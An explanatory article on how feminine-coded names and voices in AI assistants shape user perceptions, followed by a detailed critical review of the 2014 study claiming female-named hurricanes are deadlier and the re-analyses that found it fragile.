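# Feminine names and voices in AI assistants: their effect on users, and what the hurricane-name studies show

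## What makes an assistant seem female or male

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests made in ordinary language, typed or spoken. The companies that make them usually give them a name, a manner and a basic character, and often a voice. Together these make up the assistant's persona, and users perceive many personas as female or male.

Suppose two people each ask an assistant whether to buy a ten-year-old car, and both get the same reply, which advises them to have a mechanic check the timing belt first. One reply comes from "Emma" and the other from "James". If Emma's user trusts the advice less, or answers it more rudely, the wording cannot be the reason. Researchers want to know whether a feminine-coded persona (one with features that most people in a given culture read as female) changes what users expect of an assistant and how they treat it,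 and whether it reinforces stereotypes about women.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that built an AI agent to help run live and hybrid events and chose a male voice for it. A faculty stakeholder later asked for a female alternative. The paper objects that if the two versions share one personality and differ only in voice, an organiser can choose between them only by gender.

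### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as a gender, a character or feelings, to nonhuman things. People do this with very little prompting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel in which triangles and circles move about a screen. Viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

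*On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, gives a widely cited explanation of why people anthropomorphise. It proposes that they do so more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict what a thing will do, and when they lack human company. The first condition matters most for gender. People cannot see the inner workings of an unfamiliar thing, so they guess at them, starting from what they know best. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* explains that this is their own experience of being human, followed by their long experience of other people. Humanlike features bring this knowledge to mind; Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples. Gender plausibly enters at the same step, since most of the voices and names a person has come across belonged to women or to men.

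*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as largely involuntary, so a user can know that an assistant named Emma is software and still respond to the name.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish the humanlike features that a designer builds in from the human qualities that an observer infers, and complain that robot researchers often use one word for both. A company controls only the features. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) quote Amazon's branding guidelines, which state that its assistant Alexa has a persona but no gender identity. Most of the customers whose reviews they collected still referred to Alexa as "she".

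### Gender cues and how researchers check them

A gender cue is any feature that leads people to hear or see an assistant as female or male. The main ones are its name, voice and manner of speech, the pronoun others use for it, a picture or avatar, and an explicit label such as "female".

An assistant's name seems to affect which pronouns people use for it. Abercrombie and colleagues counted pronouns by computer in some 39,000 English-language reviews and forum posts about Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, which all had a female default voice in US English for most or all of the period. "She" or "her" made up between 70% and 77% of the pronouns for Alexa, depending on the website, and 81% of those for Siri. For Google Assistant, the only one without a human name, the figure was 37% in app reviews and 11% on Reddit, where "it" made up 80%. The products differ in other ways too, so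 the whole gap cannot be attributed to the name, but it is large for assistants with similar-sounding voices.

Listeners judge whether a voice is female or male mainly by its pitch. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* puts men's average pitch at about 120 hertz (vibrations per second) and women's at about 200. Listeners also use resonance, which depends on the length of the vocal tract, about 18 centimetres in men and 15 in women. Pitch and resonance together account for nearly 99% of the difference that listeners perceive. Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, add that listeners tend to hear livelier changes of pitch and loudness as more feminine, but that studies disagree about the effect of breathiness. Makers of synthetic voices can adjust all of these features.

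An assistant's manner of speech can make it seem female or male even in plain text. In an experiment reported in *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 US adults each held five three-minute typed chats with an AI language model in October 2026. Participants knew that their partner was an AI. A hidden instruction set the model to one of seven levels, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and after each chat the participant rated the partner on the same scale. Average ratings rose as the instructions became more feminine, but at both ends of the scale they were closer to the middle than the level the model had been set to. The model's replies were longer under feminine instructions, with words such as "aww" and "sweetie", and shorter and blunter under masculine ones. Subject matter also affected ratings. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly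 masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts.

Neutrality was hard to achieve. The instruction to be "neither masculine nor feminine", level 3, drew an average rating of 2.73, slightly on the masculine side. Participants throughout the experiment were asked to judge gender, so the results don't show how often people gender a chatbot without being asked.

People interpret cues differently, so a researcher comparing a female voice with a male one must first check that listeners hear them that way. According to Rosi and McGettigan, the most common test is a sliding scale from "masculine" to "feminine"; other tests make listeners choose between two categories. Psychologists call such a test a manipulation check when it is part of the experiment.

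Two voices that pass that check can still differ in more than gender. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) used one procedure to generate introverted and extroverted versions of a female voice and a male voice. Listeners could tell the two female versions apart but not the two male ones, and the introverted male voice came out with a noticeable accent from the southern United States. Anyone who compared that voice with a female one would be comparing accents as well as genders. A difference like this is called a stimulus confound, because it could explain the result in place of gender. The best protection is to use several voices or names for each gender, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

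### Stereotypes, warmth and competence

A gender stereotype is a shared belief about what women or men are like, or ought to be like. Much of the research sorts these beliefs by warmth and competence, two dimensions on which people judge one another. The common stereotype is that women are warmer and men are more competent. Questionnaires measure each quality with a short list of statements. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for instance, measured a chatbot's warmth by asking whether it was kind, friendly, warm and sociable, and its competence by asking whether it was intelligent, capable and effective.

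People tend to judge women as warmer than men, though the difference is modest. In *The honesty behind tears*, participants gave women an average warmth rating of 4.19 and men 3.77. Individual ratings varied so much that this gap was only 0.31 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a woman would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a man about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

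Ratings of competence are less predictable. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender* tested an AI that made follow-up phone calls to Chinese mothers after childbirth. Participants rated the female voice as warmer, as the stereotype predicts, but also as more competent, which contradicts it. All the participants were mothers aged 18 to 45 and the subject was childbirth, so a male voice might well have done better with other listeners on another subject.

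The two dimensions don't cover everything people believe about women. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) played listeners synthetic voices from a commercial platform. Listeners more often chose sexualised and submissive words for the female-coded voices, and dominant words for the male-coded ones. The platform markets those voices as sexualised, so the result is weak evidence about assistants used for everyday tasks such as reading out the weather, but many critics of feminine-coded assistants worry about submissiveness in particular.

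The usual explanation for why beliefs about women and men carry over to machines is that people apply social rules, including gender stereotypes, even to computers they know are not human. Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed this hypothesis, known as "computers are social actors", in 1994, after experiments in which, as Gabriel and colleagues summarise them, participants did this by being polite to computers and stereotyping them by gender. The best-known test of the part about gender is a 1997 experiment with computer tutors. Later researchers have questioned how general the rule is, arguing that people don't follow a single social script for all technology but adjust how socially they behave to the humanlike cues in front of them. If the original hypothesis is right, people should stereotype even a typed assistant with a woman's name and no other cue, whereas the revised view allows for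 almost no stereotyping in that case.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about feminine-coded assistants often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the persona changes how kind and capable users think the assistant is, and how far they think they can rely on it. This claim is the easiest to test. A researcher gives different users the same answers under different names or voices and has them fill in a questionnaire, as in the study of calls to Chinese mothers. But the questionnaire answers may not match users' behavior. A user may tick "friendly" for Emma and then follow Emma's advice as often as James's.

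The claim about treatment is that users obey the assistant less, insult it more or take advantage of it. To test this, a researcher has to record what users do, preferably when they have something to lose by their choice. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (LMU Munich, 2025) describes an example, in which more than 400 people dealt with partners labelled female or male, and exploited the AI partners labelled female.

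The last claim is that using feminine-coded machines changes how people think of or treat actual women, which researchers call spillover. Testing this requires measuring people's attitudes or conduct towards women after they have used the assistant, and comparing the results with those of a group that used a masculine-coded assistant or none. An hour in a laboratory may be too short for any change to appear. A study over months would test this concern better, but it is expensive, and people who already own a talking assistant are hard to compare with people who chose not to. Gabriel and colleagues list the reinforcement of stereotypes by female default voices among possible future harms, in a group of risks that they describe as hypothetical.

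Users could exploit a female-labelled program without treating their female colleagues any differently. People could also be equally curt with Emma and James but still come to associate women with taking orders, if most of the assistants in their homes had female names. An experiment that compares how people treat the two names would not detect this spillover.

### Main effects and interaction effects

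A hypothetical experiment with the names Emma and James illustrates how to read the results of such studies. A computer randomly assigns 400 users to four groups of 100, one for each combination of the assistant's name and theتopic of the question it answers, cooking or cars. Each user then rates the assistant's competence from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

| | Cooking question | Car question | Average |
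|---|---|---|---|
| "Emma" | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| "James" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Emma minus James | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Drawing lots in this way is called random assignment. If users picked their own assistant, older people might tend to choose James, and a gap in the ratings could then reflect age. Random assignment balances age, temperament and all other user traits across the groups, apart from chance differences. It does not remove a stimulus confound. If James also has an accent, everyone in James's groups hears it.

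A main effect is the average difference between conditions, here between the two names across both tasks. In the table it is zero. An interaction effect means that the size or direction of a difference depends on something else, here the task. Its size is the difference between the two differences, 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2 points. A researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that the name makes no difference, but it shifts the rating by 0.6 points in each task, in opposite directions. If Emma had scored 0.6 points higher in both tasks, the main effect would be 0.6 and the interaction zero.

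In *Servant Leadership Through a Gendered Lens*, about 300 people rated the warmth of a female or male manager who did or did not practise "servant leadership", a style that puts the staff's needs first. Averaged over both styles, female and male managers scored almost the same. But servant leadership raised the women's ratings from 3.59 to 5.00 and the men's from 3.02 to 5.73, a gain nearly twice as large. Something similar may hold for AI. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people often prefer male-coded agents for technical or evaluative work, and that gendered judgements of AI depend on the cues and the situation.

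Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If the ratings in each invented group have a standard deviation of 1, chance will typically throw off the estimate of the main effect by about 0.1 points and that of the interaction by about 0.2. Reducing the interaction's error to 0.1 would take 1,600 users instead of 400. Researchers can also look for interactions with the task, the user's age, the user's gender or the country, and each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. An interaction that researchers predicted in advance and others have found again therefore deserves much more trust than one that turned up in a single dataset. This caution applies to the 2014 study of hurricane names, whose main result was an interaction between a storm's name and its severity.

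## The 2014 study of hurricane names

A hurricane has no voice, face or manner, so its only gender cues are its name and the pronoun people use for it. Nobody believes the storm is a woman or a man. If a feminine name still changes how dangerous a storm seems, then a name alone can be enough to make people apply gender stereotypes to something that isn't human. The same could happen with a text-based assistant called Emma.

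In June 2014, Kiju Jung, Sharon Shavitt and Madhu Viswanathan of the University of Illinois and the statistician Joseph Hilbe of Arizona State University reported such an effect in *Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analysed deaths in past hurricanes, then ran six experiments in which people judged imaginary ones.

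### How Atlantic storms get their names

Atlantic storms had no official names before 1950. For three seasons forecasters used the military's phonetic alphabet (Able, Baker, Charlie), and from 1953 to 1978 they used only women's names, as Claims Journal (2014) reports. Meteorologists of the time thought women's names suited storms because storms were unpredictable, according to *Study*, the University of Illinois' press release on the paper. Growing awareness of sexism ended the practice in the late 1970s. Begley writes in *What's in a (Hurricane) Name?* that the first Atlantic hurricane with a man's name was Bob, in 1979. Male and female names have alternated since.

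Officials set the lists of names years ahead. In 2014, Smithsonian's *Our Gender Biases May Be Making Hurricanes With Female Names More Deadly* reported that the third storm of 2018 would be called Chris. Officials reuse each list after six years, leaving out the names of the worst storms, such as Katrina, Ike and Sandy.

Since 1979, whether a storm gets a man's or a woman's name has depended only on its place in the naming order, so forecasters cannot save gentle names for weaker storms. This comes close to random assignment. In the earlier decades, nearly every storm had a woman's name, so comparing male and female names over the whole period partly means comparing recent storms with old ones.

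### Deaths in 92 hurricanes

Jung and colleagues started with the 94 Atlantic hurricanes that struck the United States from 1950 to 2012. They left out Katrina (2005), which killed 1,833 people, and Audrey (1957), which killed 416, because such high tolls would have skewed the results. Both names are feminine, so leaving them out lowered the death toll for storms with feminine names. Of the 92 remaining storms, 54 dated from 1979 or later.

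Nine people rated each name from 1 (very masculine) to 11 (very feminine), according to National Geographic's *Why Have Female Hurricanes Killed More People Than Male Ones?* (2014). Using a scale instead of two categories let the researchers draw on differences among the older storms too. New Statesman (2014) quotes Shavitt's example that Fern is a less feminine name than Camille. But nine people is a small panel, and some names are hard to classify. The panel rated Sandy as rather feminine, whereas Begley lists it among the gender-neutral names in the experiments.

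The researchers measured each storm's severity by the cost of its damage, adjusted to present-day values, and by its lowest air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. A strong hurricane may cause little damage if it strikes an almost empty coast. Jung and Viswanathan (2014), in *Reply to Christensen and Christensen and to Malter*, argue that damage better reflects a storm's impact on places where people live.

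To relate deaths to names and severity, the team used a regression, a formula that estimates how an outcome changes with several other quantities at once. Death tolls need a special kind. They are whole numbers that can't fall below zero, and most storms kill few people while a handful kill a great many. Negative binomial regression suits counts with this lopsided spread. In outline, the formula was:

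log(expected deaths) = a + b₁ × name + b₂ × damage + b₃ × pressure + b₄ × (name × damage) + b₅ × (name × pressure)

Here "name" is the femininity rating, and the constants a and b₁ to b₅ are the values that best fit the 92 storms. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, each extra point of femininity multiplies the expected deaths by some factor. The last two terms, the interactions, let that factor change with the storm's damage and pressure.

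The paper's main finding was that a more feminine name predicted more deaths in highly damaging storms, while in less damaging storms the name did not predict deaths. Jung and Viswanathan expected this pattern because precautions make the most difference to survival in the worst storms. The interaction between name and pressure fits their account less well, since feminine names were associated with more deaths mainly in storms with higher pressure, which are weaker. The researchers set this result aside because it did not hold up in all their analyses.

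To show how large the damage interaction was, the researchers split the storms at the median damage and calculated expected deaths for the more damaging half, holding pressure at its average. The expected toll was 15.15 deaths for a storm with a name rated 3 and 41.84 for one with a name rated 9. Pacific Standard's *Hurricanes With Female Names Are More Deadly* quotes their estimate that a severe storm called Eloise could kill almost three times as many people as the same storm called Charley.

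The figures of 15.15 and 41.84 deaths are estimates from a regression fitted to all the storms, not counts of actual deaths. The second is 2.76 times the first, so each of the six points between them multiplies expected deaths by about 1.18. Over the whole scale from 1 to 11, expected deaths rise by a factor of 5.4, in line with Begley's report that the most feminine names caused an estimated five times more deaths than the most masculine. No two storms in the records differed only in name, so the comparison between Charley and Eloise holds only if the formula has the right shape and the name itself causes the difference. Smithsonian presented the estimate as an observed average when it reported that severe storms with feminine names had been almost three times as deadly on average.

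The sociologist Jeremy Freese, quoted in Gelman (2014), pointed out that the prediction implies 27 of the 42 deaths in Hurricane Eloise would not have happened if the storm had been named Charley. The researchers had denied making any claim about how much other causes of death matter. Freese replied that attributing so many deaths to names leaves fewer to attribute to other causes. Critics also disputed whether the records show any effect of names, chiefly because hurricanes were becoming less deadly over the decades in which men's names came into use.

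### The six experiments

Death records cannot show what people thought as a storm approached, so the experiments tested whether a storm's name changes people's judgement when everything else about the storm stays the same. More than 1,000 people took part, with a different group in each experiment. According to National Geographic, the first three experiments used students and the other three used people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

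In the first experiment, 346 University of Illinois students saw ten names from the 2014 list, five male (Arthur, Cristobal, Kyle, Marco and Omar) and five female (Bertha, Dolly, Fay, Hanna and Laura). They guessed each storm's intensity on a scale from 1 to 7, and on average they expected the male-named storms to be more intense. Male and female students showed the same pattern. Using five names for each gender reduces the risk that the result came from the particular names chosen, but the students saw only the names, with no forecast or map to offset any stereotype they held.

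Participants in the second experiment received more information. They read a scenario about an approaching hurricane named either Alexander or Alexandra, and those who read about Alexander predicted a riskier and more intense storm.

The earlier experiments measured people's judgements about the storm, and the third also measured what they intended to do about it. The 142 participants (students according to National Geographic, but recruited online according to Pacific Standard) each read a scenario and saw a weather map showing either Hurricane Christopher or Hurricane Christina. Those who saw Christopher were more willing to evacuate and thought the storm was riskier. An experiment with about 70 people for each name will usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation but often miss a smaller one, and it tends to overstate the effects it does find.

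In the last three experiments, participants read about a voluntary evacuation order and said how likely they were to follow it. One experiment compared the names Danny and Kate, another Victor and Victoria, and the third Alexander and Alexandra. In all three, people were more willing to evacuate when the storm had a man's name.

Press accounts give different impressions of how much a storm's name mattered. Claims Journal reported that people were "slightly" more likely to evacuate for a storm with a male name. Begley puts the gap at up to 34%, the largest relative difference in the four experiments on evacuation. With a gap that size, if 50 people in 100 said they would leave for the male-named storm, about 37 would say so for the female-named one. Begley also reports that reactions to gender-neutral names fell in between.

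The pairs also differ in more than gender. "Victor" is an ordinary English word for a winner, Alexander may remind people of a famous conqueror, and Danny and Kate are not versions of the same name. Each of these differences could have affected the results, but it would be a coincidence if all of them made the male-named storm sound worse, and the first experiment, which used ten names, had a result in the same direction.

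The scenarios may also have indicated gender through pronouns. In a comment under *Why do hurricanes with female names have a higher death count?*, a reader quotes the text about Victor and Victoria, which refers to the storm as "he" or "she" to match its name. If the quotation is accurate, that experiment measured the combined effect of a name and a pronoun. Most news reports call a storm "it", so the name alone might have less effect on people who follow the news.

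These weaknesses cast doubt on the size of the effect more than on its existence. The physicist Ted Bunn did not believe the paper's claim that names had caused deaths, but he wrote in *Female hurricane names* that he was "quite prepared to believe" that people with no other information think a storm is milder when its name is feminine.

### Why the researchers called the bias implicit

Jung and colleagues explained their results by gender stereotypes. People commonly think of men as strong and aggressive and of women as warm and passive. In their account, a storm with a feminine name therefore seems less dangerous, so people take fewer precautions, and if the storm is severe, more of them die. The experiments tested whether the name affects how dangerous a storm seems and whether people intend to leave, but they didn't record what anyone did in a storm.

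Shavitt said in the University of Illinois press release that the stereotypes are "not necessarily hostile toward women" and may amount to seeing them as warmer and less aggressive than men. Warmth is usually considered a good quality in a person, but associating it with a feminine name would make a hurricane seem less threatening.

The researchers called the bias implicit, meaning that it affects people's judgements without their intending it or agreeing with it. National Geographic reports that when the researchers asked people directly whether male or female hurricanes are more dangerous, the answers split evenly. Shavitt took this as a sign that the effects in the main experiments were implicit.

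The even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with no opinion on such an odd question may pick an answer at random, and others may notice that the question is about sexism and avoid the answer that sounds prejudiced. Viswanathan offered a better argument in the press release: the names affected people whether or not they believed that women and men have different traits. If conscious beliefs were responsible, people who held them should have reacted more strongly to the names. The paper cautions that the findings "do not definitively establish the processes involved".

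### Would people on the coast react the same way?

Jeff Lazo, an economist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research who studies how the public responds to hurricane warnings, made the most detailed objections to the experiments. He told National Geographic that there was no reason to think Illinois undergraduates answering hypothetical questions would decide as people in hurricane-prone areas would. It was also unclear how well the online participants represented people in coastal towns.

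Jung and Viswanathan replied that the results were consistent across the student groups and the online groups, whose members came from around the United States and ranged in age from 18 to 81. This reasonably addresses the worry about students, but not the worry about hypothetical questions, which all the groups answered. All six experiments also came from one team and one paper, so they cannot confirm one another as independent replications would.

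Lazo's colleague Rebecca Morss pointed out in UCAR's *A hurricane by any name* (2014) that people in a hurricane's path, unlike those answering a questionnaire, receive many pieces of information over hours or days while dealing with their families and worrying about money. The psychologist Josh Klapow similarly called a controlled experiment on disasters "absolutely contrived" in UAB's *Gender Bias May Make Female Hurricanes Deadlier* (2014). The researchers had recommended re-examining the practice of giving storms human names. Klapow thought it possible that people interpret storm names differently but saw nothing in the study that would justify a change of policy. Lazo thought the next step should be to repeat the work with people who live where hurricanes strike.

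In reply, Jung and Viswanathan argued that implicit biases can affect behavior when the stakes are high, citing research on other decisions made under stress, including a study of racial bias in police officers' decisions to shoot. They conceded that the effect of names might be weaker among people in real danger, but argued that uncertainty and stress might also make it stronger. Both are possible, but a family deciding whether to leave home usually has time to look up the storm's strength and expected path, while a police officer deciding whether to shoot has a fraction of a second.

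Lazo also argued that any effect of the name is probably tiny compared with everything else that influences evacuation, such as past experience, culture, the source of the warning and the time of day the storm arrives. Morss and Mary Hayden found that even when the National Weather Service warned of "certain death" in some areas before Hurricane Ike in 2008, some residents reacted in ways the forecasters had not expected.

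Later studies of coastal residents examined these other influences. Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*, asked people around Miami and Houston what they would do if a hurricane were forecast to hit their area, and if they were ordered to leave. They related the answers to people's circumstances, worldviews, experience of past hurricanes and sense of risk. *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* reports on 2,557 residents of the US Gulf Coast, of whom 919, or 36%, had evacuated. Predictors of evacuation included living in a mobile home, having flood insurance and relying on family or the media for the decision. Evacuation rates also varied with how high people thought the risk from wind or flooding was.

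That last result lends some support to one step in the explanation that Jung and colleagues proposed, which is that people's sense of danger affects whether they leave. If it does, anything that lowers that sense of danger, including a name, could keep some people at home. But the result does not show that names lower it during a real storm, when people have much other information.

A rough calculation from the Gulf Coast figure suggests that the effect in the experiments is too small to explain the predicted deaths. If 36 people in 100 evacuate for a storm with a masculine name, and the largest gap in the experiments, 34%, holds in real life, about 27 would evacuate for a storm with a feminine name. That means 73 would stay instead of 64, an increase of 14%. If deaths rose in proportion, a storm that killed 15 people under a masculine name would kill about 17 under a feminine one, far fewer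 than the predicted 42.

Whether the gap in the experiments could triple deaths depends heavily on how many people leave. If 90 in 100 left for a storm with a masculine name and 67 for one with a feminine name, the number staying would rise from 10 to 33, enough to triple the deaths. People can also protect themselves without leaving, for example by moving to a stronger building nearby. But if names affect survival mainly through evacuation, the gap could triple deaths only where almost everyone leaves when the storm has a masculine name.

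## How the hurricane finding fared under re-analysis

Jung and colleagues released their data with the paper, and other researchers began re-running the analysis within days. Most of them focused on the death records and said much less about the experiments.

### Why a storm's date matters

Suppose a storm's name has no effect on anyone, but forecasts and buildings improve over the years, so that storms before 1979 kill 30 people on average and later storms kill 10. These numbers are invented.

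| | Storms with women's names | Storms with men's names | Deaths per storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1978 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1979–2012 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The 60 storms with women's names killed an average of 20 people each (1,200 in total), twice the average of 10 for the 30 storms with men's names (300 in total). But the averages are identical in the later period, the only one with both kinds of name.

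The real records are lopsided in the same way. StatsChat's *Are girl hurricanes less scary?* (2014) pointed out that about twice as many of the hurricanes had female names as male names. Bunn warned in *Female hurricane names* that anything else that changed how deadly hurricanes were over time would look like an effect of names.

The researchers replied that adding the number of years since each storm to the regression had made no difference. They added that even the early storms could count as evidence, because they had rated how feminine each name was on a scale.

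The second answer depends on how well people can rank women's names by femininity. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, had 32 online participants rate the storm names again. Across all the names, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones (1 would be perfect agreement). Much of that agreement came from telling women's names from men's, which is easy. The correlation was 0.83 among women's names alone and 0.67 among men's. Comparisons among the early storms depend almost entirely on the finer, less reliable distinctions between women's names.

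A more direct check is to analyse each period separately. National Geographic reported that neither period gave a significant result in the original paper. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong less than 5% of the time. For the 54 storms since 1979, the p-value of the interaction between name and damage was 0.073. In a written response to the press coverage, quoted in New Statesman, Shavitt said that 54 storms were too few for a significant interaction.

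Two months later the team reported that the interaction was significant in those 54 storms after all. Jung and Viswanathan explained that they had neglected to use robust standard errors, a way of calculating uncertainty that relies less on the regression's assumptions. With robust errors the p-value fell from 0.073 to 0.004, and it was 0.02 when they sorted names into just male and female. The estimated effect did not change. Textbooks recommend robust errors for this kind of regression, but in small datasets they are often too small, which makes results look more certain than they are.

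The simple averages for the later period show a much smaller gap than the regression's estimates. In a statement that a commenter quotes on Andrew Gelman's blog, the researchers reported that 16 severe storms with male names since 1979 had killed an average of 23 people each, and 14 with female names had killed an average of 29. The gap is 6 deaths, while the regression predicted a gap of 27 between a masculine and a feminine name. The gap of 6 also depends on leaving out Katrina, which would raise the average for female names to about 149.

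### Four critical letters

The journal printed four letters disputing the analysis of deaths in 2014, and the original team answered all of them.

Björn Christensen and Sören Christensen objected to the influence of the few storms that had killed 100 people or more. When they left those storms out, the effect of names disappeared. They also thought the interaction between name and air pressure contradicted the main finding, and they pointed to the extreme death toll that the regression predicted for Hurricane Sandy.

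Jung and Viswanathan replied that negative binomial regression is designed for skewed counts, so deleting the high ones is invalid. This is generally right, but their team had itself deleted the two deadliest storms. According to Simonsohn and colleagues, the team did this after running the regressions with those storms included, because the storms made the model fit badly. A textbook by Hilbe, the paper's own statistician, describes 35 ways of dealing with that kind of bad fit.

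The reply was stronger on air pressure. The Christensens had calculated the effect at pressures that hardly any storm reaches, and only one hurricane in the data had a pressure of 920 millibars or less. The pressure interaction was also absent from the storms since 1979, and it weakened when the team re-estimated it on 1,200 random resamples of the data, while the damage interaction stayed significant.

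Steve Maley compared storms with women's and men's names directly and argued that four very deadly storms were responsible for the apparent effect. He was also surprised by how many people had died far inland in three of the storms with women's names. In *Reply to Maley*, Jung and Viswanathan (2014) removed those inland deaths (113 for Camille, 101 for Diane and 50 for Agnes), and the interaction remained significant (p = 0.016). They also defended counting inland deaths, arguing that people's sense of danger matters inland too, because more than half of US deaths from tropical cyclones happen there, many of them because drivers think they can get through flooded roads.

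Maley and the team also disagreed about how surprising it is that the six deadliest hurricanes since 1950 all had female names. The team put the probability at 10%, roughly the chance of picking six female names at random from a list that is two thirds female. A one-in-ten coincidence is not rare, so the team's own figure gives little reason to suspect that the names affected the death tolls.

Daniel Malter questioned the use of storms from before 1979. He also added another interaction to the regression, between a storm's pressure and its damage, so that the link between damage and deaths could differ between strong and weak storms. With that term included, the effect of names disappeared. The original team replied that there was no theoretical reason to include it.

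There is, however, a statistical reason to be flexible about how the regression models damage. The original regression relates the logarithm of deaths to damage in dollars, so each additional $10 billion multiplies the expected deaths by the same factor. If each $10 billion doubled the toll, $70 billion would multiply it by 128. Real death tolls are unlikely to climb so steeply. If the formula is wrong about the few costliest storms, the estimated effect of their names can shift to compensate for the error.

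The statistician Bob O'Hara made this criticism soon after the paper appeared. An ecologist who had at first found the study convincing tested the criticism in *Female hurricanes reloaded*, a post on the blog theoretical ecology. Regressions that allowed the effect of damage to level off fitted the data better. The best of them did not include the name, but one that did scored almost as well (592.4 against 592.2, on a measure where lower is better and a gap under 2 is small). The ecologist concluded that the data neither establish nor rule out an effect of names, and called the large effect predicted for the costliest storms "VERY fragile" because there are so few such storms.

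Bakkensen and Larson (2014) went further in the last letter, *Population matters when modeling hurricane fatalities*, and removed damage from the regression. They argued that damage does not cause deaths. A storm that hits a crowded coast both destroys more buildings and kills more people, so an analysis that includes damage but leaves out population can give misleading estimates for the other variables. They replaced damage with the US population, the population density of five coastal counties near the point of landfall, or both. Taken together, the terms involving the name did not differ significantly from zero in any of the three versions.

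Jung and Viswanathan (2014), in *Reply to Bakkensen and Larson*, objected that without damage the regression no longer tests their hypothesis, which is about damaging storms. They showed that the version with US population fitted the data worse than their own, and pointed out that the average hurricane crosses 150 counties, not five. They also proposed a simpler correction, scaling up each death toll by the growth in population since the storm, so that Hurricane Edna's 20 deaths in 1954 became 39. With this correction, the interaction between name and damage was still significant (p = 0.002).

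A footnote in the same reply unintentionally raises the problem of dates again. Using the critics' regression, the team calculated that when the US population was low, a storm would kill 29 people if it had a feminine name and 6 if it had a masculine one. When the population was high, the figures were 12 and 15. But the US population has grown every year, so a low population means an early storm. Hardly any early storms had masculine names, so the figure of 6 is an extrapolation. For recent storms, where a real comparison is possible, the difference almost disappears.

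### 1,728 ways to analyse the same storms

Each letter reported that the effect disappeared when one or two choices in the analysis were changed, and each reply reported that it returned when others were changed. A reader without training in statistics has no good way to choose between them. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) instead ran every analysis they considered reasonable.

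A specification is one complete set of choices about how to analyse a dataset. For the hurricanes, the team varied five choices:

- which extreme storms to leave out
- whether to rate names on a scale or sort them into female and male
- whether to use negative binomial regression or an ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths
- whether to look for a main effect of the name or for an interaction, and with which measure of severity
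- whether to allow for the storm's year

Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. The specification curve shows the estimates from all of them, ordered from lowest to highest.

Simonsohn and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more when a hurricane had a feminine name, with a median of 1.63 more. Nearly all of the estimates, 1,704, showed more deaths for feminine names, as Jung and colleagues had predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. Even with the original paper's storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other analytic choice made the result nonsignificant.

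That 1,704 of the estimates agree in direction is weak evidence of an effect, because they all come from the same few dozen storms and would tend to agree whether or not names matter. To see what chance would produce, the team shuffled the names among the storms at random, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications. They did this 500 times. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the 37 found with the real names are no more than chance would usually produce.

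Shuffling the names assumes that any storm could have received any name, which was not true before 1979. If early storms were deadlier, this would strengthen the link between female names and deaths in the real data but not in the shuffled data. That would bias the test towards finding an effect, yet it found none.

The median of 1.63 deaths cannot be compared directly with the original estimate of 42 deaths against 15, because Simonsohn and colleagues calculated their estimates for an average storm, while Jung and colleagues were predicting deaths in severe ones. Jung and colleagues could also object to the specifications that test for a main effect, since their hypothesis concerned an interaction. Simonsohn and colleagues answer that Jung and colleagues' stated hypothesis was that feminine names lead to more deaths, and that 90% of the storms killed someone, so precautions could have mattered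 in nearly all of them. Simonsohn and colleagues' figures come from the 2015 version of their paper. In the published version of 2020, they list the same analytical choices and again conclude that the hurricane finding is "not robust at all".

### A study of names that held up

The same method can also support a finding. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé either a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha or Jamal, or a name such as Emily or Greg. They also made some résumés better than others, for example by adding a foreign language or removing a gap in employment. They concluded that employers called back applicants with Black names less often, and that those applicants gained less from a better résumé.

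| Finding | Median estimate | In the predicted direction | Significant | Shuffled datasets with at least as many significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine storm names, more deaths | 1.63 deaths | 1,704 of 1,728 | 37 of 1,728 | 85% |
| Black names, fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 | under 0.2% |
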